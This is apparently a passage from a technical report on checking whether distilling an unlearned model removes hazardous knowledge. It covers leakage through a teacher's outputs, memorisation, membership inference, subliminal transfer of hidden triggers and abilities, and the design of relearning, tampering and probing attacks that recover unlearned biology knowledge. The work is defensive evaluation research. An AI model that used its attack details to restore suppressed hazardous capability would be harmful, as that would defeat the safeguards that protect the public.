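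However, these teachers had not unlearned anything. A student that copied an unlearned teacher perfectly would also copy its bad answers on the forget set. The teacher's soft labels can leak forgotten facts only if its outputs still reveal those facts in some contexts, which may well happen if unlearning only suppressed the knowledge.

Lee et al. found this kind of leak in their preliminary experiment on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. The student performed well on the forget data even though they had removed it from the distillation set. They explained that the stories to forget and the stories to keep were probably so similar that the teacher's predictions on the stories to keep revealed what was in the others, as in their data-centre example. English and Korean rarely share a context, which would explain why filtering worked for those languages.

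Another of their TinyStories results is more worrying for certification because it involved an unlearned teacher. They made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into another small model, which remained vulnerable to relearning attacks. They mention this only briefly and give no figures. But hazardous biology, like stories involving trees, is hard to separate from harmless text, so this failure may be a better guide to what would happen with biology than the success with Korean.

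An assessor can look for such leaks before distillation starts by finding harmless passages in the corpus that a forgotten fact could complete. The assessor then compares how probable the teacher makes the fact there with how probable it is under a model that was never taught it. A developer could also plant invented facts in the original model, unlearn them along with the real ones, and later test the student for them. If the distillation texts do not contain the invented facts and the student starts from random weights, any that the student knows must have come from the teacher.

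### Memorised passages and traces of training data

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, examined how much of this memorised text a student inherits. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million web passages, then used the same passages to distil it into a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the small model on the passages without a teacher. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens of it, produced the next 50 exactly.

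The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the small model with ordinary fine-tuning 0.17% and the distilled student 0.07%. In two other model families, distillation reduced memorisation even more relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give the exact text high probability even when its predictions are uncertain, while distillation allows a flatter distribution.

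The clearest sign of inheritance is a passage that both teacher and student memorised but the ordinary small model did not. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary model had not, and the student reproduced only 18 of them. A student trained instead on hard labels (text the teacher wrote, rather than its probabilities) had the same overall rate of 0.07% but inherited 50 passages. This is probably because a teacher asked to continue a memorised passage writes it out, which puts it in the student's training text.

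This is good news for privacy, but word-for-word memorisation is a much stricter measure than knowledge of a fact, since a model can explain a procedure without reciting a particular description of it. The measure also covers passages that the student saw in training, whereas Behrens and Zdeborová tested held-out items. That may be why a higher temperature reduced memorisation in the Pythia student but helped students in the other study recover items they had never seen.

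Membership inference is a more sensitive test. The attacker tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data, for example by checking whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability. Jagielski and colleagues applied this test to distillation in 2023, using one attack, one distillation method and small models. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to seven attacks and six distillation methods for language models. The researchers split 11,000 instruction-and-answer examples in half, trained the teacher on one half and distilled it on the other, so the student never trained on the teacher's half.

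The main score, the AUC, is the probability that the attack ranks a random text from the teacher's data above a random text from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. The best attack scored 0.98 against a teacher from the OPT family with 2.7 billion parameters. Against students with 1.3 billion parameters, the best attack scored between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the distillation method. Students with 0.1 billion parameters leaked less, with the best attack scoring between 0.53 and 0.65, but they were also less capable.

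A student can therefore carry a statistical trace of text that it never saw and cannot recite. Zhang and colleagues found that membership attacks worked best on creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, while word-for-word extraction worked best on classification and on questions about a supplied text. For a knowledge-removal certificate, a membership signal is a warning rather than a failure, because it shows that something passed from teacher to student but not that anyone could use it. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so an assessor would run the same attack on a never-taught model for comparison.

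### Starting weights and subliminal learning

A student that starts from the original model already has the knowledge, and the oracle-matching experiment showed that imitating a clean teacher almost perfectly does not remove it. Subliminal learning suggests that a student whose starting weights are related to the teacher's might also acquire knowledge during distillation, even if neither those weights nor the training texts contain it.

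Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version of their experiment in which a teacher is told, for example, "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers. A student trained only on those lists sometimes begins to name cats as its favourite animal. According to Tang and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues theorised that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

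Because a prompt can easily give a model a liking for cats but can't easily give it hazardous knowledge, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Owls* whether a new ability could pass from teacher to student in the same way. They trained a Qwen teacher on 50,000 examples of an arbitrary mathematical function, a small random network that turns four numbers into four others. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed all digits and task-related words from its outputs.

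A student that started from the same base model and trained on this material could partly compute the function. It explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. Before training, only 0.1% of its answers had the right format. The result required soft labels, because a student trained on the teacher's text alone learned the format but nothing useful about the function.

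Another experiment in the paper is closer to the case of a teacher with hidden knowledge. The researchers trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on number sequences the teacher generated. The sequences contained no names and no French, yet the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. A student can therefore acquire a behaviour that its teacher never displays in the distillation data. But the teacher still displayed this behaviour when a prompt contained a female name, and nobody appears to have tested whether knowledge suppressed by unlearning passes to students in the same way.

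Transfer was much stronger when the student came from the same model family as the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised a Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after similar training, against 9.3% for its control. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect across families. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none before training. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

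Variants of one model probably count as related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and one to reason at length. It used steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations to produce a trait. Vectors from one version helped predict the trait-influenced outputs of the other, including number lists, whereas vectors from a different model family did not. This measures compatibility rather than transfer itself, but it suggests that a student built from another variant of the teacher's model deserves the same suspicion as one built from the teacher's own base.

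Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. But Tang and colleagues produced the transfer in a Pythia model while training all of its weights. A developer who distils that way therefore cannot rule out this transfer, although the title of the paper on the cat experiment describes the effect as an artefact of LoRA.

They also used checkpoints from different points in Pythia's 143,000 steps of pretraining as students, training them on soft labels. A nearly blank checkpoint from step 2,000 acquired almost nothing from well-trained teachers, and the ability to acquire a preference appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000. This supports the use of fresh initialisation, but the support is limited because a full distillation run also teaches the student language, so the student may become able to acquire preferences long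 before the run ends.

Filtering the texts can't stop subliminal learning, since they already look harmless. Developers often keep only the teacher's most likely tokens to save storage, and Behrens and Zdeborová suspected that this would stop memorised items from leaking. It did not prevent subliminal transfer when Dubiński and colleagues kept only the top 32 tokens, and when Tang and colleagues varied the number, a preference for bears transferred most strongly with 5 to 30. Removing animal names from the loss worked better, sharply reducing transfer between copies of the same model and almost eliminating it from a small Pythia model to a larger one. A developer could try the same with terms from the forget set, but no short list of names covers hazardous knowledge.

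An assessor should therefore ask for the full history of the student's starting weights. A small model from another company also needs checking, because it may have learned the hazardous material in its own pretraining. Running a relearning attack on the starting weights before distillation would show whether they already contain the knowledge. To detect transfer during distillation, the developer can train a control student from the same starting weights with a teacher that never had the knowledge. Dubiński et al. and Tang et al. used similar controls for the traits they studied.

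### Contaminated texts, second teachers and later training

The distillation texts may contain facts from the forget set. This is most dangerous when the developer adds an ordinary next-token loss to the distillation loss, because the student then learns to predict the text itself, including those facts, regardless of what the teacher predicts. With the distillation loss alone, contaminated text can be harmless, as the Korean text was for the fresh student in the oracle-matching experiment.

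Even so, a student can memorise text that its teacher has not. In an early experiment, Borkar and colleagues continued pretraining a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with soft labels from the 12-billion-parameter one. The student memorised far fewer passages than its teacher, but it memorised 92 that neither the teacher nor an ordinary model of the student's size had. A comparison of total rates would miss these, so an assessor also needs to compare the models item by item.

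Cleaning the corpus works well against this kind of memorisation. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages that their main student had memorised and repeated the distillation, the new student memorised only four passages. They could also predict in advance which passages a student would memorise, using how predictable each passage was to the teacher and how well it compressed. Their classifier identified every memorised passage in its test sets, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged had been memorised.

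In those test sets, a quarter of the passages were memorised. In the full million, where memorised passages are much rarer, the same error rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms alongside the 706 real cases. A developer who only wants to delete the memorised passages would lose little by deleting the false alarms too. But the classifier finds repetitive text rather than hazardous facts, so it cannot replace a search for forget-set material.

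In some distillation methods, the student generates the training text and the teacher scores it, so there is no fixed corpus to search. Zhang and colleagues found that membership leakage rose as they increased the share of student-generated text. On the largest GPT-2 student, the AUC of one attack rose from 0.69 with no student-generated text to 0.76 when the student generated all of it. The developer would have to log this text during training so that an assessor could search it afterwards.

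A second teacher can give a student the knowledge that was removed from the first. Developers may use several models to produce training data, and the certificate covers only one of them. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (Michel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers that learn from several teachers in turn. Each teacher had been trained on a shared group of images and another group of its own. A student trained only on the shared group scored 38% on the first teacher's own group. Adding related images that no teacher had trained on raised the score to 77%, although the student had still seen no images from the first teacher's own group.

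The student then learned from a second teacher. Its score on the first teacher's group fell to 43%, and its score on the second teacher's group rose to 80%. An uncertified teacher could therefore pass on knowledge through images that neither it nor the student had seen before. The kind of image mattered, since adding handwritten digits slightly lowered the average score. Classifying pictures is also very different from knowing a laboratory procedure, so the experiment shows that a student can learn this way, but not how much a language model would learn.

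The fall from 77% to 43% does not show that a clean final teacher removes earlier contamination. The student may still have the knowledge despite its lower score, and Michel and colleagues did not try to bring it back by fine-tuning. It is safer for a developer to list every model that supplied targets or synthetic text, and to treat any that still has the removed knowledge as a source of contamination.

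Training after distillation can give the student knowledge that was removed from its teacher, especially if the developer has another model write the training examples. If that model is the original, which still has the knowledge, its answers may state the removed facts outright. Relearning attacks, which briefly train a model on relevant text, show that training can restore removed knowledge, but no published experiment appears to have measured how much of it ordinary later training restores to a distilled student. Tests run straight after distillation would miss anything the student learns before release, so assessors need to test the final weights and test again after any update that changes them.

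## Relearning curves: running the attack on both models and reading the result

A relearning curve plots a model's score on the removed knowledge against the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker has taken. As in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the curve usually climbs steeply for a model that only suppresses the knowledge and more slowly for one that never had it. Attacking the teacher and the student in the same way should show which of them holds more of what the developer tried to remove. But the curves also depend on the attack's settings, and a careless choice can make either model look better.

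### The procedure

The assessor attacks the student, the teacher, the original model and the never-taught reference in five steps:

1. Divide the removed facts into three groups: one for fine-tuning, one for choosing the attack's settings and one for the final score.
2. Fix the budgets in advance, for example 10, 50, 500 and 5,000 fine-tuning steps, with the same texts for every model.
3. For each model separately, try a range of learning rates and find the best one for each budget on the second group of facts. Every model gets the same number of trials.
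4. Repeat the best attack with several random seeds, which change the order of the texts, and average the scores on the third group of facts.
5. Plot each model's average at each budget. The resulting line approximates the upper envelope of the model's curves, meaning the best result from any learning rate at that point.

The highest of ten noisy scores tends to overstate what the best learning rate achieves, and the overstatement is larger for a model whose results vary more between runs. Choosing the rate on one group of facts and reporting the score on a second group removes most of this bias. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the assessor has to widen the range, because a better rate may lie outside it.

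Each budget may also need its own run, because many fine-tuning recipes lower the learning rate gradually to zero at the last step. In a 500-step run, the rate is still high at step 50, and the score there may be lower than an attacker would get from a run planned for 50 steps. Running the attack once and recording intermediate scores takes less compute, but it works best with a constant learning rate.

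### Why one learning rate can favour either model

A simplified model of training shows the problem. Suppose that x is the distance between a model's current weights and weights at which the knowledge is fully back, and that the loss is ½λx², where λ is the curvature (how sharply the loss rises with distance). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance to

x′ = (1 − ηλ) · x

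Suppose the teacher has a curvature of 10 and the student has a curvature of 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the teacher recovers everything in one step, while the student still has about a third of the distance to go after five. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student recovers everything in one step, while the teacher's distance quadruples at every step and its training diverges. The two models are equally exposed, because an attacker who chose the rate to suit each model would need only one step for either. But an assessor who used only the first rate would conclude that the student was much safer, and one who used only the second would conclude that the teacher was.

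Real networks have many curvatures, and common optimisers partly adjust for them, but curvature still differs between models. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, estimated how far unlearning changed the curvature of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the texts to be forgotten. The estimated curvature shifted by about 52% for RMU and 56% for gradient ascent. It also shifted by about 22% for three methods that left the model almost untouched, so some of each figure is presumably noise. A freshly initialised student will differ from the original at least as much, since it shares none of the original's weights.

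Ataee and Triantafillou also ran a relearning attack, using a single learning rate of 0.00001. They chose this rate because it is at the cautious end of the range other researchers use, and they make claims only about how the models rank at that setting. The attack raised the accuracy of a Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with gradient difference only from 24.7% to 27.2% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

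Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, got a very different result with the same unlearning method on a closely related model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried nine fine-tuning settings, with learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.0001, along with attacks on the model's internal signals. The best attack raised the biology score from 25% to 67%, close to the original model's 70%. The two unlearned models were not identical, so the attack may not be the only reason for the different results. Still, the comparison is a good reason to distrust claims that a model resists relearning when it was tested at only one low learning rate.

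### How long to run the attack

A tiny amount of fine-tuning is enough to show that most teachers still hold the removed knowledge. Che and colleagues used eight methods to remove biology knowledge from a model. For every method that kept the model useful, fine-tuning brought back more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on the biology questions. They report that this took no more than 16 steps and 128 examples, although their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples.

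Almost any student that improves on such a teacher would therefore survive 50 steps. To find out whether a student resists relearning as well as a model that never had the knowledge, the assessor needs to know how long such a model lasts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides the best evidence at a realistic scale. It trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering text about biological threats out of the pretraining data. The filtered models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, which is 20 times as many steps and nearly 40 times as many tokens as Lee and colleagues used against their Korean models.

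A comparison that stops at 500 steps can show that the student resists relearning for longer than its teacher, but not whether the student would relearn the material by step 2,000 when a never-taught model would not. Running the attack for too long is also uninformative, because even the never-taught model learns the material given enough relevant text. The four models' curves then lie close together and give little evidence of what each model knew at the start. The informative budgets are those at which the original and never-taught models are still far apart.

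### Choosing the attack data

A relearning attack can teach facts as well as recover them, so Deeb and Roger proposed a stricter design in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). The attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the removed facts, then tests it on others that can't be inferred from the first group.

Suppose the developer removed the founding dates of 200 towns. The attacker trains the model on 100 of the dates, and the assessor tests it on the other 100. Knowing when one town was founded does not help anyone guess the date of another. If the model's answers about the second hundred improve sharply, those dates must have been in the weights already, and the training only made them accessible again. Deeb and Roger used this design on knowledge from pretraining and recovered 88% of the models' accuracy from before unlearning.

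The training and test groups can't share facts. Benchmarks often contain several questions about the same fact in different words, so training on one can reveal the answer to another in the test group. Fine-tuning can also improve held-out answers by teaching the model the format of the questions. Both effects also raise the score of the never-taught reference, so it remains necessary even with held-out facts. If its score on the test group rises a lot under attack, the training questions probably reveal some of the test answers.

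Held-out facts work less well for skills, because training on some arithmetic problems can teach a model to solve others, as happened with the never-taught model of Lee and colleagues. Hazardous knowledge includes both isolated facts and general skills, such as finding flaws in software. For skills, the assessor has to rely on the difference between the student's relearning curve and the never-taught model's, because testing on held-out problems cannot distinguish recovering a skill from learning it for the first time.

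Deeb and Roger found that unlearning may look more robust than it is when the model learned the facts in a short extra phase of fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. A developer who plants invented facts to track what passes to the student should therefore mix them into the pretraining data, and should not take easy removal of facts added later as a sign that older knowledge is gone.

#### Harmless data

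An attacker may not need any of the removed material to recover the knowledge. In some of their attacks, Che and colleagues trained the models on ordinary biology papers from the WMDP retain set. A single training step on 64 of these texts raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. The models could hardly have learned that much from one step on harmless papers, so most of the gain must have come from knowledge they still had.

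Companies also commonly train released models on harmless data, and one that adapts a model to its own biology documents may restore the removed knowledge without meaning to. An assessor should therefore draw separate curves for three kinds of attack data: some of the removed facts, harmless texts from the same field, and unrelated text such as Wikipedia articles. The student has to be at least as clean as its teacher on all three.

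When a developer has removed several subjects, an attack on one may restore another. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU as flooding the model's internal signals with noise, which fits what Shone and Dunlap found in unlearned checkpoints. If the same noise covers biology and cybersecurity, training that removes it for one could remove it for the other. Scoring every removed subject after every attack would catch this and add little compute, because fine-tuning uses most of it.

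### Reducing a curve to a number

A certificate needs a rule that evaluators can apply, so they must reduce each relearning curve to one or more numbers. Three measures are common, and they can disagree. The scores below are invented examples for a teacher and a student of the same size.

| Fine-tuning steps | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 100 | 58% | 45% |
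| 500 | 60% | 62% |

The student scores 13 points lower than the teacher after 100 steps, which favours the student, but 2 points higher after 500. The teacher reaches 50% after 20 steps, and the student after about 220 if its score rises evenly between measurements. The average score over the run (the area under the curve divided by the number of steps) is 57% for the teacher and 50% for the student.

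The number of steps to a threshold is easy to explain, for example by saying that an attack takes eleven times as long. But the threshold is arbitrary, and if a model never reaches it, we can report only that it didn't do so during the test. The area uses the full curve, but it depends heavily on where the test stops. In this example, the last 400 steps make up 80% of the width. A student that fully relearned the removed knowledge in the first few steps of a long test could still have a better area than its teacher if its curve then levelled off slightly lower.

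The score at a fixed budget fits the claim best, because "at least as clean" has to hold at every budget. The assessor should set several budgets, including a very small one and the largest that a serious attacker might use. In the example, the student fails at 500 steps unless the agreed margin is at least 2 points, even though it does better on the other two measures.

Some researchers report the gain under attack, which is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before. This is a poor measure for certification, which depends on how much knowledge the attacker ends up with. Ataee and Triantafillou tested one method that hardly changed the Llama model, and the attack raised its biology score only from 69.8% to 70.5%. The gain was close to zero because the method had not removed the knowledge in the first place.

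### Placing the student between two references

Raw scores are hard to interpret without knowing what full knowledge and full ignorance would look like under the same attack. The normalised position supplies both ends of the scale. Let M be the attacked model's score at a given budget, O the original model's score and N the never-taught reference's score, all after the same attack. Then

position = (M − N) / (O − N)

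A normalised position of 0 means the model does no better than one that never had the knowledge, and a position of 1 means it does as well as the original model. The robustness ratio of Lee and colleagues uses the teacher as one end of its scale, so its meaning changes with the quality of the teacher. The normalised position uses the original model instead, so the assessor can place the teacher and the student on the same scale.

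In an invented test, the original scores 62% after 50 steps, the teacher 58%, the student 36%, and a reference model that was never taught the knowledge 33%. The original leads the reference by 29 points. The teacher keeps 25 of those points, or 0.86 of the lead. The student keeps only 3, or 0.10, so by this measure distillation has removed nearly all of the knowledge.

If the student is much smaller than the teacher, its size may explain part of its low score. To check, the developer trains two more models of the student's size, one with the knowledge and one without.

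| Score after 50 steps | Teacher's size | Student's size |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the knowledge | 62% | 45% |
| Teacher | 58% | |
| Student | | 36% |
| Model never taught it | 33% | 28% |

Against these references, the student's position is (36 − 28)/(45 − 28), or 0.47, almost halfway between a small model that never had the knowledge and a small model that has all of it. The student does better than its teacher, which is at 0.86, but it is far from free of the removed knowledge. Comparing 36% with 58% hid this because most of the difference came from model size.

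The best small comparison model that has the knowledge is a second student, distilled from the original model on the same texts for the same number of steps. It differs from the certified student only in its teacher, so any difference between their relearning curves is due to the unlearning. The small model that was never taught the knowledge is harder to get, though it takes much less compute to train than one of the teacher's size. Without it, an assessor can show that unlearning affected the student but not how much knowledge is left.

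The position is not the share of facts that survived, because relearning speed need not rise in proportion to what the weights hold. It can also fall below 0, for example when a badly damaged model learns more slowly than one that never had the knowledge. Like the robustness ratio, it is unstable when its denominator is small. If the references are 4 points apart, a 2-point error in the student's score moves its position by 0.5, so the assessor should report the raw scores too.

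### Size and architecture

An attacker can also train a smaller student for more steps on the same budget, because the computing needed for each step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If the student has an eighth as many parameters as the teacher, training it for 400 steps costs about as much as training the teacher for 50. The assessor should therefore compare the models both at equal steps, which shows how fast each one learns, and at equal cost, which shows how much an attacker with a fixed budget could recover from each. A student that resists relearning better than the teacher at equal steps but worse at equal cost is the easier target of the two.

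Differences in architecture can also bias the comparison. Two models may split text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens can amount to more text for one of them. The procedure above therefore fixes the texts rather than the number of tokens. The choice of which weights to train matters too. Ataee and Triantafillou used LoRA on the same parts of the network that most of their unlearning methods had changed, which makes sense for testing how easily those changes can be reversed. But unlearning never changed any weights in a student trained from a random start, so the same attack would target a weak point that only the teacher has. Trying both LoRA and full fine-tuning on every model, and keeping the better result for each, reduces this problem.

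### General damage and its repair

Unlearning often harms abilities that the developer wanted to keep, and this can distort a relearning curve in either direction.

Damage can make a model look resistant to relearning. Che and colleagues tested Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Their best attack raised the TAR model's biology score only from 28% to 36%, by far the lowest result of the eight methods. But the model could hardly write fluent text. It scored 1.2 on MT-Bench, which grades written answers out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original model. Such a model resists relearning partly because it can do very little, and no developer would release it or distil from it.

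Ataee and Triantafillou saw the same pattern with gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B. General accuracy fell from 65.7% to 26.8%, close to guessing, and the attack recovered none of the forgotten material. But a collapse in general accuracy does not reliably prevent recovery. The same method reduced Zephyr-7B to 26.3% on general questions, yet the attack raised its average score on the forgotten subjects by 16.5 points.

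Damage can also make a model's unlearning look worse than it is, because fine-tuning may repair the damage. Adaptive RMU, a variant of RMU, reduced the Llama model's accuracy on hazardous biology to 26.9%, and the attack brought it back to 68.7%, almost the original score. But the attack also raised accuracy on ordinary biology from 47.5% to 77.5% and on ordinary computer security from 30% to 75%, although it trained only on texts from the forget set. These last two tests are small, so their figures are rough. Even so, some of the rise on the hazardous questions may reflect a restored ability to answer biology questions in general.

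To estimate how much of the teacher's gain under attack comes from repairing damage done by unlearning, the developer can apply the same unlearning method to a never-taught model and attack that model too. This is a better control than an undamaged never-taught model, which has nothing to repair. Suppose the control rises from 27% to 45% under attack and the teacher rises from 27% to 69%. The 18 points that both gained could come from repair and from the attack texts, while the teacher's further 24 points are evidence that its weights still held some of the removed knowledge.

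Distillation may leave the student more or less damaged than its teacher, and Lee and colleagues' Gemma students were only partly repaired. A gap between the two models' relearning curves may therefore come from a difference in general ability. Plotting general accuracy next to the score on the forgotten knowledge at every budget shows when this may be the case.

### What fine-tuning results reveal about other attacks

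Most users will never fine-tune a model, so it would help if relearning curves also indicated how well the model resists clever prompts. Che and colleagues tested this on 65 unlearned models, made from checkpoints at different stages of the eight methods. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompting and six kinds of tampering (changing the model's weights or internal signals).

Fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of the danger from prompting attacks. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompting attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack that most of the researchers could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Nobody can search all possible prompts, so it is useful that a fine-tuning result gives some idea of how bad an undiscovered one might be.

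Fine-tuning on hazardous texts gives a cautious estimate, but it was a poor guide to which models were most vulnerable to prompts. It recovered a lot of knowledge from nearly every model, including those that prompts barely affected. Milder interventions, such as fine-tuning on unrelated text, deleting the least important weights and disturbing the internal signals, followed the prompting results more closely. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict a model's worst result under prompting, adding tampering attacks to the mix raised the correlation between prediction and result from 0.77 to 0.83.

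The results carried over much less well to a different test of the same subject. Success in tampering on the WMDP questions added little to what the plain WMDP scores already predicted about results on the Institute's own evaluation of hazardous biology. An assessor with relearning curves for multiple-choice questions therefore cannot assume that they hold for longer tasks, and would need to repeat the attack with each kind of test the certificate covers.

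All 65 models were derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and none was a distilled student. Their weights still held the knowledge, which may be why fine-tuning recovered it more easily than prompts did. A student trained from fresh weights may have little left for fine-tuning to uncover, but the right prompt could still elicit a fact that leaked through the teacher's predictions. Nobody appears to have checked whether fine-tuning still gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can recover from such students. Until someone does, a good relearning curve cannot replace testing the student with prompts.

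## Probes for latent knowledge and why they can disagree with relearning

A probe is a small classifier used to recover a fact from the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Unlike a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the model, probing leaves the model unchanged and needs much less compute. It can find knowledge that never appears in the model's answers. But a model can relearn the removed facts quickly even when a probe fails to find them.

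### How a linear probe reads a fact

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, or blocks. Between blocks it represents the token as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and each block adds something to that vector. Suppose a developer has removed some people's birthplaces from a model. To probe for them, an assessor takes four steps:

1. Give the model an unfinished sentence about each person, such as "Ada Finch was born in the city of".
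2. Record the vector h at the last token, after a chosen block.
3. Train a classifier on the vectors for some of the people, with their birth cities as labels.
4. Test the classifier on the vectors for the other people.

A linear probe gives each city c the score

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

and guesses the city with the highest score. Training sets the weights w_c and the constant b_c. The probe can succeed on people it has never seen because it learns what a vector looks like when the model is about to answer "Paris", whoever the sentence is about. If the vector holds no trace of a person's city, the probe can only guess. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge* gives the usual reason for choosing such a simple classifier.

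A more powerful probe might compute the answer on its own. According to the 2025 paper, using a simple probe makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The split by person in steps 3 and 4 is essential because the vector also carries the person's name. In GPT-2 Small, a vector has 768 numbers, so a probe for 12 cities has more than 9,000 weights, enough to learn from the labels which city goes with each name. If the assessor tested the probe on new sentences about the same people, it would score well even on a model that had never been taught the facts. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found that a probe trained to tell one memorised text from one similar text was always perfectly accurate because it could recognise the words. They therefore trained on several memorised texts and tested on one they had left out.

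John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The assessor trains a second probe on random labels, which only the probe itself can learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe with 90% accuracy on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, so most of its accuracy may come from the probe's capacity to learn labels. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tests, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective.

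Hazardous knowledge usually takes more than one word to express. For longer answers, *LUMOS* (2026) describes a probe that takes as input the vector at the end of a question and a proposed answer, and learns to tell right answers from wrong ones. *LUMOS* trains a separate probe for each layer and uses development data to pick the best layer. The wrong answers have to be as plausible as the right ones, or the probe may learn to recognise the style of the wrong answers.

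### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. To produce its output, a model normalises its final vector and multiplies it by a matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The lens applies the same two steps to the vector after an earlier block:

probabilities after block l = softmax(U · norm(h_l))

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. If "Paris" is likely after block 20 and very unlikely in the final output, the later blocks are suppressing it.

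The method assumes that the middle blocks represent words in much the same way as the last block. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the method unreliable on some model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer, but the assessor then has to check that the correction isn't supplying the answer.

### Models with known contents

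In *Compared to What?*, Arsalan Kaleem checked these measures on models built so that their contents were certain. Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12. Of these people, 48 were for forgetting, 60 were for keeping, and 48 were controls that no model ever learned about. The experiment used GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 596 million. For each, Kaleem made three kinds of "anchor" model:

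- The present anchor learned the facts and never unlearned them. It answered every question about the 48 people correctly.
- The absent anchor is a never-taught reference, trained from the same base model without those 48 people. It answered 2% to 6% of the questions correctly.
- The suppressed anchor unlearned the facts while Kaleem kept its lower blocks frozen, so that only the upper blocks could change.

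Freezing guarantees that the knowledge remains because a block's output depends only on the blocks below it. One suppressed anchor had the first 27 of Qwen3's 28 blocks frozen. For any input, its last block received the same vector as the present anchor's last block, with the same information about the person's city, so only that block could hide the information. Other suppressed anchors had about three quarters of their blocks frozen.

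Kaleem compared the models at a matched point, the earliest at which they answered at most 15% of the forgotten questions, kept at least 80% of the present anchor's accuracy on the retained people, and predicted ordinary text nearly as well as before. Each measure gave every forgotten person a score. The AUROC, the same statistic as the AUC used earlier for membership attacks, compares these scores with the never-taught model's. An AUROC above 0.5 means the tested model tends to score higher, and 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the two models. Never-taught models from other random seeds scored between 0.44 and 0.56 on most measures, which shows how much variation to expect from chance.

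Ordinary questions failed this test because the suppressed anchors scored 0.51 to 0.58 on both the training questions and paraphrases. An assessor who relied on answers alone would have passed models that certainly held the facts. Probes, the logit lens and relearning all separated the suppressed anchors from the never-taught model, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 1.00.

### Where probes and relearning disagree

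Kaleem then applied the measures to models unlearned in the ordinary way, by training every block or, for RMU, a few chosen blocks. One unlearning method was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make the forgotten answers less likely than they were under the original model. For the relearning test, Kaleem followed Deeb and Roger's design, fine-tuning each model on half of the forgotten people and measuring the gain in accuracy on the other half.

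| AUROC against the never-taught model | Suppressed anchors | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last block | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, peak in middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The probe and the relearning test disagree most clearly on the RMU model. The probe detected no more knowledge of the facts in this model than in one that had never learned them, but the RMU model relearned them at least as readily as the suppressed anchors did.

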